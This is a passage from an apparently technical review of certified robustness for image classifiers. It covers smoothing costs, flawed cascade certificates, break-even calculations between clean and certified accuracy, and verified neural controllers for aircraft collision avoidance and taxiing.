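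Using a better network has helped more than routing. At the same radius, the single smoothed model of Carlini and colleagues has higher clean and certified accuracy than ACES at θ = 0.2. An operator could combine the two, because ACES can use any smoothed classifier as its certified network.

A router can also choose the amount of noise for each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the smoothing certificate remains valid if the noise level stays constant within the certified radius. Smoothing the router guarantees this, and again the smaller of the two radii applies. On ImageNet, the system has 74.0% clean accuracy and certifies 48.0% of images at radius 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. In the same tests, the method of Carlini and colleagues with the noise level σ fixed at 0.5 had slightly higher clean accuracy (74.4%) and certified slightly more images at radius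 1.0 (52.4%), but certified none at 2.0. With σ fixed at 1.0, it certified 24.0% at radius 2.0, but clean accuracy dropped to 56.0%. Routing is therefore useful when the required radius varies, but an operator who knows the radius in advance should choose one noise level for it.

### Cascades that give false certificates

A cascade is a simpler way to combine certified models. It runs them in a fixed order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate, or the last model's answer if none does. Earlier papers treated the cascade as certified at an input whenever one of its models was. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is wrong, even if every model's own certificates are valid.

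Suppose the first of two models in a cascade classifies a stop sign as a yield sign but cannot certify its answer. The second model certifies "stop", so the cascade returns "stop" as a certified answer. An attacker then makes a small change, within the certified radius, that moves the image deeper into the first model's "yield" region. The first model can now certify "yield", so the cascade returns that instead. Neither model changed its answer, and each certificate is valid for the model that issued it, but the attacker changed which model's answer the cascade returns.

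Mangal and colleagues built an attack based on this principle and tested it on published cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the worst case, it changed the answer for 88% of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and certified as robust. One cascade had 97% certified accuracy by its own certificates but classified only 11% of images correctly under attack. Almost every cascade had lower accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of its best single model, so adding models usually made the system less robust.

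The attack works because a cascade lets the attacker choose among the models' ordinary mistakes. An attacker can also remove every certificate, so that the cascade returns the last model's answer unprotected.

If a system uses a certified model when it gives a certificate and an accurate model otherwise, an attacker may remove the certificate and then fool the accurate model. With smoothing or Lipschitz bounds, an image is guaranteed to be safe from this attack within the required radius if its original certified radius was at least twice the required one. ACE avoids the problem by certifying the selector that chooses between the models.

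Voting is a sound alternative. If more than half of the models certify the same label, none of those votes can change within the radius, so the majority cannot change either. Mangal and colleagues prove that their weighted voting scheme keeps certificates valid. But a voting group can outperform its best member only if its models are different enough to correct one another and similar enough to agree, and nobody had yet designed a training method to produce such models.

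### The cost of each certificate

If a network has a known Lipschitz bound, the same run that produces its answer also yields a certificate, with almost no extra computation. Brau and colleagues explain that in many designs the constrained weights are computed once after training and stored, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one. A few designs, such as those using SOC layers, repeat part of that computation for every input. Complete verification is too slow for real-time use on networks of practical size, and even the faster incomplete verifiers are not yet fast enough.

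Smoothing runs the model thousands of times per input. Sun and colleagues measured 14 seconds per image for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies on one high-end graphics processor, and 23 seconds for their routed version. To certify every frame from a camera that takes 30 images a second, an operator would need about 420 such processors for ordinary smoothing. According to *RRISE* (2026), using 100,000 copies takes more than 1,500 processor-hours for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or nearly two minutes per image. *Position* notes that the copies can run on many processors at once. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

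Using fewer copies reduces the radius the system can certify. If every copy gets the same label and the allowed error is 0.1%, the system can certify a radius of 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, 2.7σ with 1,950, and only 1.1σ with 50. Fifty copies may still be enough to choose a label, so an operator could label every input by vote and compute a certificate only when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

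Lipschitz networks suit fast systems much better than smoothed models do, but the best smoothed models are still far more accurate on ImageNet. An operator who needs both speed and accuracy has an incentive to accept a weaker kind of guarantee.

### Proxy certificates that hold on average

Some newer methods replace most of the smoothing runs with a prediction of their result, which takes little compute. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the votes. It then uses conformal calibration, which checks predictions against held-out data to bound how often future ones will fail. The proxy certificate of Zargarbashi and colleagues uses a related approach without a second network.

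Before release, the developer sets a threshold as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabeled images typical of those the system will receive (the experiments used 200 to 500), and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. Add random noise to each image once and record the model's top score.
3. Find the lowest threshold that very few of the images without a full certificate would pass.

In operation, the system runs the model on one noisy copy of the new image and approves the answer if the score passes the threshold. Choosing the label still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 runs instead of 2,000.

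The guarantee limits false approvals, in which the system approves an answer that an attack within radius r has changed. In the main experiments, this could happen for at most 5% of inputs on average, even if an attacker altered every one. Attacks can raise an image's chance of passing, so the developer has to allow a lower rate during calibration. By the same reasoning as for the smoothing radius, that rate is

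Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5, it is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The calibration also counts one extra failure as a precaution, so the lowest rate it can establish with 500 images is 1/501, or 0.2%. That is above 0.08%, so 500 images are too few for the proxy to approve anything at radius 0.75.

The table shows the ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 at radius 0.14. In the last row, the system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy does not accept the input.

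| Method | Guarantee | Images certified or approved | Runs for the certificate | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | For each input | 70.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | On average | 56.1% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, then full smoothing | On average | 72.4% | 779 | 829 |

The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%, well below the limit. The proxy falls further behind full smoothing at larger radii. At radius 0.5, it approves 29.0% of images, while full smoothing certifies 54.7%. Heavier calibration, which the developer runs only once, narrows this gap by using up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image. For a vision transformer at radius 0.5, it raised the approved share from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for full smoothing.

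An average guarantee is much weaker than one for each input. A full smoothing certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false for any image, including one an attacker picked. The proxy's 5% limit is an average over typical images, so the error rate can be higher for a rare class. An attacker who chooses which photographs to submit can also look for those on which the proxy fails. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes attackers do not control which images arrive. The developer also has to recalibrate if ordinary inputs change over time.

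Repeated attempts are another risk because the system draws new noise for each submission. If an attacked image has a 2% chance of passing, 50 submissions give it a 64% chance of passing at least once. An operator would have to limit resubmissions for the average to be a useful guide to the risk from a persistent attacker.

Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses where some false approvals are acceptable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. Running full smoothing after the proxy does not restore the per-input guarantee, because answers the proxy approved never get the full check. An operator who needs that guarantee could use the proxy's score only to refuse inputs that would probably fail, and run the full certificate on all the others. At radius 0.14, this would avoid at most about 30% of the certification runs, since 70%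 of images pass the full check and would still need it.

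## Choosing the measure from the deployment requirement

Whether clean or certified accuracy is the better measure depends on how often attackers alter the inputs, how many of their changes a certificate covers, and how much harm each kind of error does. An operator can use these to calculate the share of attacked inputs above which a certified model does less harm than one with higher clean accuracy.

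### The break-even share of attacked inputs

Suppose an operator is choosing between an accurate model with no protection and a certified one. The calculation needs five quantities:

- p is the share of inputs that attackers have altered.
- D is the clean accuracy the operator gives up by choosing the certified model.
- c is the certified accuracy at the required radius.
- q is the share of attacks that stay inside that radius.
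- k is the cost of an error caused by an attack, if an ordinary error costs 1.

Unaltered inputs make up a share 1 − p of the total, and the certified model's extra errors on them cost (1 − p)D per input. On attacked inputs, assume that the unprotected model always fails and that both models fail outside the radius. The certified model then avoids errors worth pkqc. The two amounts are equal when

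(1 − p)D = pkqc, or p = D / (D + kqc).

The unprotected ImageNet model of Carlini and colleagues has 88.6% clean accuracy. Their smoothed model has 82.8% clean accuracy and 71.1% certified accuracy, so D is 0.058 and c is 0.711. If k and q are both 1, the certified model is the better choice once attackers alter more than 7.5% of inputs. If an attack-caused error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one (k = 10), the threshold falls to 0.8%. If instead only a tenth of attacks stay inside the radius (q = 0.1), it rises to 45%. Making both changes returns the threshold to 7.5%, because only the product of k and q matters.

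The table repeats the calculation for larger radii and for LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues. Every row uses the 88.6% classifier as the alternative.

| Certified model | l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Break-even, k = q = 1 | Break-even, k = 10, q = 1 | Break-even, k = 1, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 7.5% | 0.8% | 45% |
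| Smoothing | 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 17% | 2.1% | 68% |
| Smoothing | 2.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% | 49% | 8.8% | 91% |
| LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 43% | 7.1% | 88% |

Increasing the radius from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers the threshold only if the larger radius covers at least 2.6 times as many attacks, and increasing it to 2.0 does so only if it covers about 12 times as many. Real attackers seldom seem to calculate tiny changes, so q is probably small in many deployments.

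### How the assumptions affect the threshold

An ordinary classifier fails under nearly every attack of this size, but some alternatives do not. If the alternative model still correctly classifies a share a of the inputs attacked within the radius, the operator should replace c with c − a. In the brightness tests of *TSS*, for example, the certified model had 70.0% certified accuracy and 2.2 points less clean accuracy than the ordinary model, whose accuracy under attack was 18.4%. These figures give a threshold of about 4%. If the alternative is the best adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, c − a is negative, so no share of known attacks would justify the certified model.

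Two of the simplifications make the threshold too high. A certified model may withstand some attacks outside the radius, and certified accuracy is only a lower bound on its accuracy against attacks within the radius. But if attackers can choose which inputs to submit, c is too optimistic and the threshold is too low.

The cost ratio k is easy to overestimate. A pedestrian suffers the same injury whether or not an attacker caused the error, so k may be close to 1 where the harm is physical. The ratio is large when attackers can choose the most damaging error or repeat it many times, as in fraud.

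Small test sets add further uncertainty. The 82.8% was measured on 1,000 images, so its 95% margin of error is about ±2.3 points. With c unchanged, this error alone means the 7.5% threshold could be anywhere from about 5% to 10%.

### Attackers who respond to the model

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar formula for adversarial training. The break-even share of attacked inputs is the loss of clean accuracy divided by the sum of that loss and the gain in accuracy under attack. For a well-known CIFAR-10 network, this share is about 17%. The formula weights both kinds of error equally. The robustness figures come from attacks, so a stronger attack would raise the break-even share.

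Their analysis also includes running costs, which are high for smoothing. If each answer from the certified model costs an extra r, measured in ordinary errors, the threshold becomes

p = (D + r) / (D + kqc).

With r = 0.01, the 7.5% in the ImageNet example rises to 8.8%.

Samsinger and colleagues then treat the situation as a game in which attackers also weigh what they could gain and lose. If failed attacks go unpunished and each attempt takes few resources, attackers do best by attacking every input they can, however small the chance of success. The share p then equals the share of inputs that attackers control. Samsinger and colleagues think this could realistically be as low as 1%, in which case an operator might do better with the undefended model even if attackers never stop trying.

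If attacks require substantial resources, p can depend on which model the operator deploys. Suppose an attack is worthwhile against the accurate model but not against the robust one. Attackers stop once the operator deploys the robust model, which gives the operator a reason to switch back, and then the attacks resume. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize, and attackers alter exactly the break-even share of inputs. An operator who sees few attacks on a certified model therefore cannot conclude that the protection was unnecessary, since it may be keeping attackers away.

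### What a test set can support

Break-even shares compare average costs, but a safety requirement usually limits how often a system may fail. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

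A perfect score on 1,000 images supports a failure rate of at most 0.3%, and one on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images supports at most 0.03%. To support a rate of one in a million, the developer would need three million images without an error. Aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. The ImageNet classifier in the example gets 11.4% of images wrong, so a system that used it would have to meet any such limit by other means.

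The trials must also be independent and resemble actual use. A camera that takes 30 images a second collects 108,000 in an hour, but consecutive images show almost the same scene, so they count as far fewer than 108,000 independent trials.

Certificates don't solve this problem. Each one covers infinitely many inputs, but they are all tiny variations on one photograph. With sensor noise of one gray level, two full-size ImageNet photographs of an unchanged scene would be an l2 distance of about 2.1 apart, so a certificate of radius 0.5 for the first would not cover the second. Almost no future photograph will fall inside a region the developer has already certified.

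If all n test images are correctly classified and certified, the developer can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of future inputs would be wrong or lack a certificate. Certification strengthens this conclusion by covering every attack within the radius, which no number of trial attacks could do, but it doesn't lower the 3/n bound.

Running the certifier in operation doesn't close the gap either, because certified answers can still be wrong.

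### Average certified radius

When a requirement specifies a radius, the natural measure is certified accuracy at that radius. Many papers on smoothing instead rank models by average certified radius, the mean radius over all test images, with wrong answers counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using it. They found ten papers at major conferences since 2020 that customized the model and claimed a new best result, and seven of these based the claim on average certified radius alone.

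Their simplest objection is that a useless classifier can get an excellent score. Take two equally common classes and noise with σ = 1. One classifier always answers with the first class, so it is right on half the images and gives the same answer on every noisy copy. The other is right on every image and gives the correct answer on 90% of the noisy copies. With 50 noisy copies per image, the constant classifier has the higher average radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies the other classifier leads, 0.756 to 0.750, and with 200 the constant classifier leads again, 0.913 to 0.909.

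At the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores about 1.9 and the second classifier scores at most 1.28. Certified accuracy is more informative here. At a required radius of 1.0, the second classifier certifies every image and the constant one certifies half. The constant classifier still certifies half at a radius of 2.0, where the second certifies none.

The average also rises when a model improves on images that are already easy. With σ = 1, increasing the agreement on an image from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to its radius. For an image that the model always misclassifies, the same gain requires raising agreement on the right class from zero to 76%. Sun and colleagues exploited this by discarding hard images during training, giving easy ones more weight and searching for noise that would still fool the model on them. The table compares their model with two others on CIFAR-10,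 all with σ = 0.5. Gaussian training only adds noise to the training images, and CAT-RS had the highest average radius at this noise level before their model.

| Training method | Average radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
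| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The model with the highest average certified radius has the lowest clean accuracy and certifies the fewest images at radius 0.25. An operator who needs that radius would do best with the simplest method, while one who needs 1.0 or 1.5 would have good reason to choose the new model. The extra radius on easy images helps only against attacks that large. Sun and colleagues also warn that a face recognition model could have a high average radius and still never learn some difficult faces.

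They recommend fixing a radius first, then looking for the model with the highest certified accuracy at that radius, using a noise level chosen for it. If the number of noisy copies may vary, they suggest publishing the distribution of agreement rates across the test images. A model with more images than another above every agreement rate from 50% to 100% is better for any number of copies.

### Combined scores and probabilistic robustness

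Some researchers combine accuracy and robustness in one number. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, take the geometric mean of clean accuracy and average certified radius, with the radius expressed as a share of the largest one considered:

score = √(accuracy × average radius).

With a geometric mean, rescaling the radius does not change how the models rank. Capping the radius also prevents constant classifiers from scoring well. With ten equally common classes, a constant classifier has 10% accuracy and an average radius of at most 10% of the cap, so its score is at most 0.10.

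On CIFAR-10, the training method of Nurlanov and colleagues reached an average radius of 18% at 75% clean accuracy, twice the radius of an earlier method. Its score is 0.37, compared with 0.26. But a model with 50% accuracy and an average radius of 27% would also score 0.37, and few operators would find the two equally useful. The score sets an exchange rate between accuracy and robustness without using any information about the deployment. An operator who wants a single number can use the expected cost per input instead:

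(1 − p) × (1 − clean accuracy) + pk × (1 − qc).

Probabilistic robustness measures how likely a model is to stay correct under a random change within the radius. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) develops a middle course between ordinary and adversarial training, which trains models to be robust to most changes instead of all of them. It shows that learning probabilistic robustness needs no more examples than ordinary learning, while learning worst-case robustness can require arbitrarily many. *PRBench* (2025), the first benchmark for such training, compares 13 methods on accuracy, efficiency, and probabilistic and worst-case robustness.

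The share of random changes that leave a model's answer intact is a suitable measure for sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody controls, but it is a poor guide to security. If that share is 99.99%, an attacker who tries 10,000 random changes has a 63% chance of finding at least one that alters the answer. An attacker who can inspect the model may need far fewer attempts.

### Choosing from a Pareto front

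An operator can also use the break-even formula to choose between two certified models, but first needs to know which models are available. Kaulen and colleagues mapped the Pareto fronts of four training methods to find out.

The older methods are IBP and CROWN-IBP, and the newer ones are MTL-IBP and SABR. SABR sends only a small box around a likely attack through the network. For each method and task, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the weight on each loss. The search scored each combination by clean accuracy and a quick-to-compute lower bound on certified accuracy. A complete verifier then examined the best combinations, spending up to 1,000 seconds per image.

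Nearly every earlier published result lay below the new fronts, meaning that other settings of the same method improved at least one accuracy without lowering the other. The largest gains were on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, where most of the apparent difference between SABR and MTL-IBP had come from poor settings. In an earlier benchmark, SABR had 30.6% clean and 21.0% certified accuracy, far behind MTL-IBP's 36.0% and 27.7%. After the search, SABR reached 40.6% and 28.9%, close to MTL-IBP's 39.8% and 30.7%.

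The table compares two well-tuned models for each task, with clean accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it. The last column gives the share of inputs that must be exceeded by attacks for the second model to be the better choice, if k and q are both 1. This calculation uses the difference between the two certified accuracies in place of c.

| Task | l-infinity radius | SABR | MTL-IBP | Break-even |
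|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 82.0% / 64.1% | 79.9% / 64.5% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.1% / 34.3% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 65% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 42.1% / 27.4% | 39.8% / 30.7% | 42% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, choosing the model with the higher certified accuracy means giving up two points of clean accuracy for less than half a point of certified accuracy. This makes sense only if attackers alter most of the inputs or their attacks are very harmful. Developers who tune for certified accuracy alone can easily end up with such a model.

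The main experiments behind the fronts used only one seven-layer network, small images and l-infinity changes. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings on the test images, which inflates the accuracies. They also trained each combination of settings only once during the search, so a model could reach the front by luck. When they retrained the chosen models with three seeds, which determine the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, some models proved worse than others on both measures.

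An operator could draw a front for its own task with less computation. Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. For SABR at radius 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,585 to 227 hours.

### Variation between training runs

The standard deviation across the three seeds was at most half a point, so Kaulen and colleagues disregard smaller differences. By that standard, the 0.4-point advantage in certified accuracy at radius 2/255 is too small to count.

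Le and Cao found far larger variation among their ten digit networks, which they trained normally. They also trained ten networks to detect frost in NASA pictures of Mars, again varying only the seed. All 20 networks had four layers, and training stopped at 99.4% accuracy for digits and 84% for frost. The table gives the share of 100 test images that a verifier could prove robust within five minutes per image.

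| Task | l-infinity radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Among the digit networks, the certified share varied by as much as 83 percentage points. Clean accuracy barely varied for either task, so it did not reveal such differences. Some of the variation in certified share may reflect how easily the verifier could analyze each network, since the certified count excludes images it could not resolve in time.

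Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement in these papers was 9.85 points, and none of them reported a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that the improvements are probably unconvincing. They are right to call for confidence intervals, but their conclusion goes too far, because developers of certified models train them to be easy to certify. The well-tuned digit networks of Kaulen and colleagues have about 94% certified accuracy at radius 0.3, more than 40 times the radius at which Le and Cao's networks averaged 54%. The networks of Kaulen and colleagues also vary little between seeds, which suggests that certified training removes most of the problem, although the two studies used different architectures.

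A developer could train several networks and keep the one with the highest certified share, but its advantage may not carry over to new images. Le and Cao split the 100 test images into halves and compared each network's results on the two. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but between 0.31 and 0.83 for frost. With only 50 images in each half, chance probably explains part of the weaker correlation for frost. The developer should still certify the chosen network again on images that were not used to choose it.

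### From hazard to measure

The calculations need a list of what can go wrong with the inputs. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for vehicle cameras. Engineers list the factors that can degrade an image, define a few levels for each and write a requirement for every feasible combination. Malicious attack is one of the paper's 22 factors, alongside scratches, low light, a misplaced sensor and windshield distortion. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a vehicle.

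An operator could combine this approach with the break-even calculation:

1. Name the harmful outcome, the wrong answer that leads to it, and its cost when an attacker causes it and when nobody does. This gives k.
2. List what could alter the input, and estimate how often each alteration occurs and how large it is. This gives p and, for any available certificate, q.
3. Choose a measure for each alteration. For natural changes, use accuracy on images that contain them. For small random noise, use probabilistic robustness. For attacks that a certificate covers, use certified accuracy at the required radius, and for other attacks, use accuracy under the strongest known ones.
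4. Draw the Pareto front for the task and compare the models on it, varying k, p and q over their plausible ranges.
5. Work out the number of test images from the tolerable failure rate. If it is out of reach, add safeguards so that the system depends less on the model.
6. Certify the exact network that will go into use, on fresh images.

Shahbeigi and colleagues use the example of a car that must detect pedestrians at a crossing from 50 meters away. Most of the listed hazards are natural and change the image far more than a norm certificate allows, so q is close to zero. The harm to the pedestrian doesn't depend on who caused the error, so k is close to 1. The car also needs an answer within a fraction of a second, which rules out smoothing. If LipNeXt's ImageNet figures applied here and its certificate covered 1% of attacks, the break-even share would be almost 99%. The developer should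 choose the more accurate model and measure how often it detects pedestrians in each condition.

Even if engineers consider each of the five groups of factors separately, there are 252 feasible combinations to test. To support a miss rate below one in 1,000 for each combination, the developer would need 3,000 independent encounters with no misses in each, or 756,000 in all. Combining factors from different groups, such as a scratched lens in low light, could produce up to about 81 million situations, so the developer would have to test the most dangerous ones first.

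When a bank reads the amounts on photographed checks, customers control the image file, and a successful fraud might cost 100 times as much as an ordinary misreading that a clerk corrects. The accuracy loss from using a certified network is also small. Le and Cao's ordinary digit networks average 99.5%, while a certified one from Kaulen and colleagues has 98.7% clean and 93.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.3. If errors on separate digits are independent, the ordinary network reads 97.9% of four-digit amounts correctly. The certified one reads 94.7% correctly and can certify all four digits for 77% of amounts.

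With k = 100 and 10% of attacks inside the radius, the bank would break even if fraudsters altered about 0.4% of checks. If the certificate covered only 1% of attacks, the break-even rate would be about 4%. The bank should therefore examine past fraud attempts to see how many the certificate would have covered. It should also consider a radius below 0.3, because changes of that size can turn some digits into others.

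Customers can choose which check to submit, so the bank also needs to send uncertified amounts to clerks. Up to 23% of honest checks would then need review. Before deciding, the bank should measure that share and how often the certified amounts are wrong, since clerks would not review those.

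## What safety-critical projects and regulators rely on

In the check-reading example, clerks handle the amounts that the network cannot certify. Aircraft engineers have designed a collision-avoidance system on the same principle, with a lookup table as the backup instead of clerks. The system combines an accurate network with a check of every answer that matters, but it is still a research design.

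### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

Every large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. ACAS X is its planned successor, and the version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises on turning left or right. Its developers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that the table needs over 2 GB of memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a flight computer with 512 MB as an example of current aircraft hardware.

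Engineers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes 45 networks that take up about 3 MB in total. Each network handles one combination of previous advice and time interval, which leaves five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. At four bytes per number, 3 MB allows about 17,000 weights per network, whereas LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network for photographs, has up to two billion parameters.

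*Reluplex* also introduced a verification tool of the same name and used these networks as its case study. Christensen and colleagues call the tool the first solver of its type designed for deep networks, and say its developers applied it to ten properties of the early ACAS Xu networks. Each property is a requirement on how the network scores the possible advice in some range of situations. For instance, an engineer might require that the network never advise a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left.

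Such a property can cover a large region of inputs and specify which answers are acceptable there, whereas a robustness certificate covers a small region around one recorded input and shows only that the answer stays the same. Engineers can write such a property for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so they can define a set of situations by limiting a few numbers.

Even if the network's advice is acceptable at each moment, the encounter could still end in a collision, because each turn changes the network's next input. Ruling this out requires a closed-loop analysis, which follows the network and the aircraft together over time. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) completed one for two simplified open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, and found both safe. A year later, *Safety Verification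 of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted that nobody had such a proof for the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed the early ACAS Xu networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They rounded the aircraft's possible states to a grid and worked backward from collisions to find the situations that could lead to them. The system was unsafe even under the favorable assumptions that sensors are perfect, aircraft follow advice instantly and exactly, and the intruder flies straight.

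By then, researchers had been proving properties of the same networks for about five years. The earlier proofs were correct but addressed a narrower question. Certified accuracy has the same limitation because it describes individual outputs, while a vehicle acts on thousands of them in a row.

### A network backed up by table entries

A hybrid design from 2021, presented in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, keeps the networks but corrects them wherever they might disagree with the table. Christensen and colleagues describe how it works:

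1. Divide the possible inputs into boxes whose edges follow the grid of the table.
2. For each box, use a verifier to check that the network can give only advice that agrees with the table.
3. Store the table's entries for every box that the verifier could not confirm.
4. In flight, look for the current situation among the stored boxes first, and ask the network only if it isn't there.

The combined system agrees with the table everywhere in the boxes, although the network alone does not. The designers ran a fast, incomplete verifier first and used slower solvers for the boxes it left undecided. To keep the problem small, they fixed the speeds of both aircraft and the time to their closest approach, which left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. Their two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The stored entries took up 162 KB and 39 KB, compared with 122 MB and 218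 MB for the networks.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built the first public version, which they call a Safety Net, for the two simplified open-source systems. They ran the networks on every grid point of the table, rather than proving anything about boxes, and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
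| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers of 100 neurons | 3 | 5 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per answer on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

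This design requires no trade-off between clean accuracy and the guarantee. The stored entries correct every error at the grid points, so even a poor network would give a correct system, and a more accurate one would need less memory. This is possible only because the table gives the right answer for every grid point, and no such table exists for photographs.

The memory savings are less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their two simplified systems with the 4 GiB that the ACAS Xu table would need, but the simplified systems' own tables have only about 2.2 million and 36 million grid points. A plain list with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than either Safety Net. Storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the vertical system to an estimated 20 MiB. The design might save far more at full scale, where Christensen and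 colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion grid points for each ACAS Xu network, but nobody has built a full-scale version.

The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the real situation to the nearest grid point, while the original table blends the values of neighboring points, so the two can give different advice between points. The 2021 design does not have this gap because its proofs cover whole boxes. Neither design comes with a proof that the table's own advice is safe.

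### Taxiing by camera

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centerline of a taxiway, has too many possible inputs to list. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading angle, and a controller steers using both estimates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies a version with 24 layers and color images of 360 by 200 pixels, which gives 216,000 values per image. Even if each value had only two settings, there would be 2²¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible images.

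*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. The paper's team tested an earlier version of the system in a flight simulator, using 30-second runs under varied conditions, such as different times of day. In the version that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied, the network's estimates were off by an average of about 1.2 meters for distance and 7.9 degrees for angle. Such errors do not always lead to a dangerous path, because the controller constantly receives new estimates and can correct the aircraft's course. Determining whether they do requires an analysis of the whole system.

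Păsăreanu and colleagues made this analysis possible by leaving out the network itself. They sorted the aircraft's true position into five classes and its heading into three, then counted how often the network chose each class on 11,108 test images. It classified the position correctly 62% of the time and the heading 70%. When the aircraft was heading straight, for example, the network classified it as straight in 67.5% of images, as turning to one side in 30.4%, and as turning to the other in 2.1%.

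These percentages replaced the camera and the network in a simple model of the taxiing aircraft. A probabilistic model checker then calculated the chance that the aircraft would be more than 8 meters from the centerline, and so off the taxiway, or turn by more than 35 degrees. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. Clean accuracy, broken down by type of error, was therefore enough to estimate the safety of the whole system without a certificate.

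They also added a check during operation, using rules derived from the network's internal signals to predict when an estimate will be off by more than a meter or five degrees. If an image breaks a rule, the system takes another image, and after ten failures in a row it stops the aircraft or switches to a safe mode. About 82% of the test images passed. The network was right about the heading on 76% of those, compared with only 42% of the rejected images. The check reduced the calculated risk of leaving the taxiway.

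If each image failed independently, ten failures in a row would happen about three times in 100 million. But consecutive images of the same taxiway are not independent, because glare or fog could make all ten fail. The real system would probably stop more often than the model predicts.

A robustness certificate could serve as this check, and Păsăreanu and colleagues name local robustness as an option. They couldn't use existing tools for it, partly because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes and because they did not have its training data. Their study shows where a certificate would fit into a safety case for the whole system, but not how much it would help.

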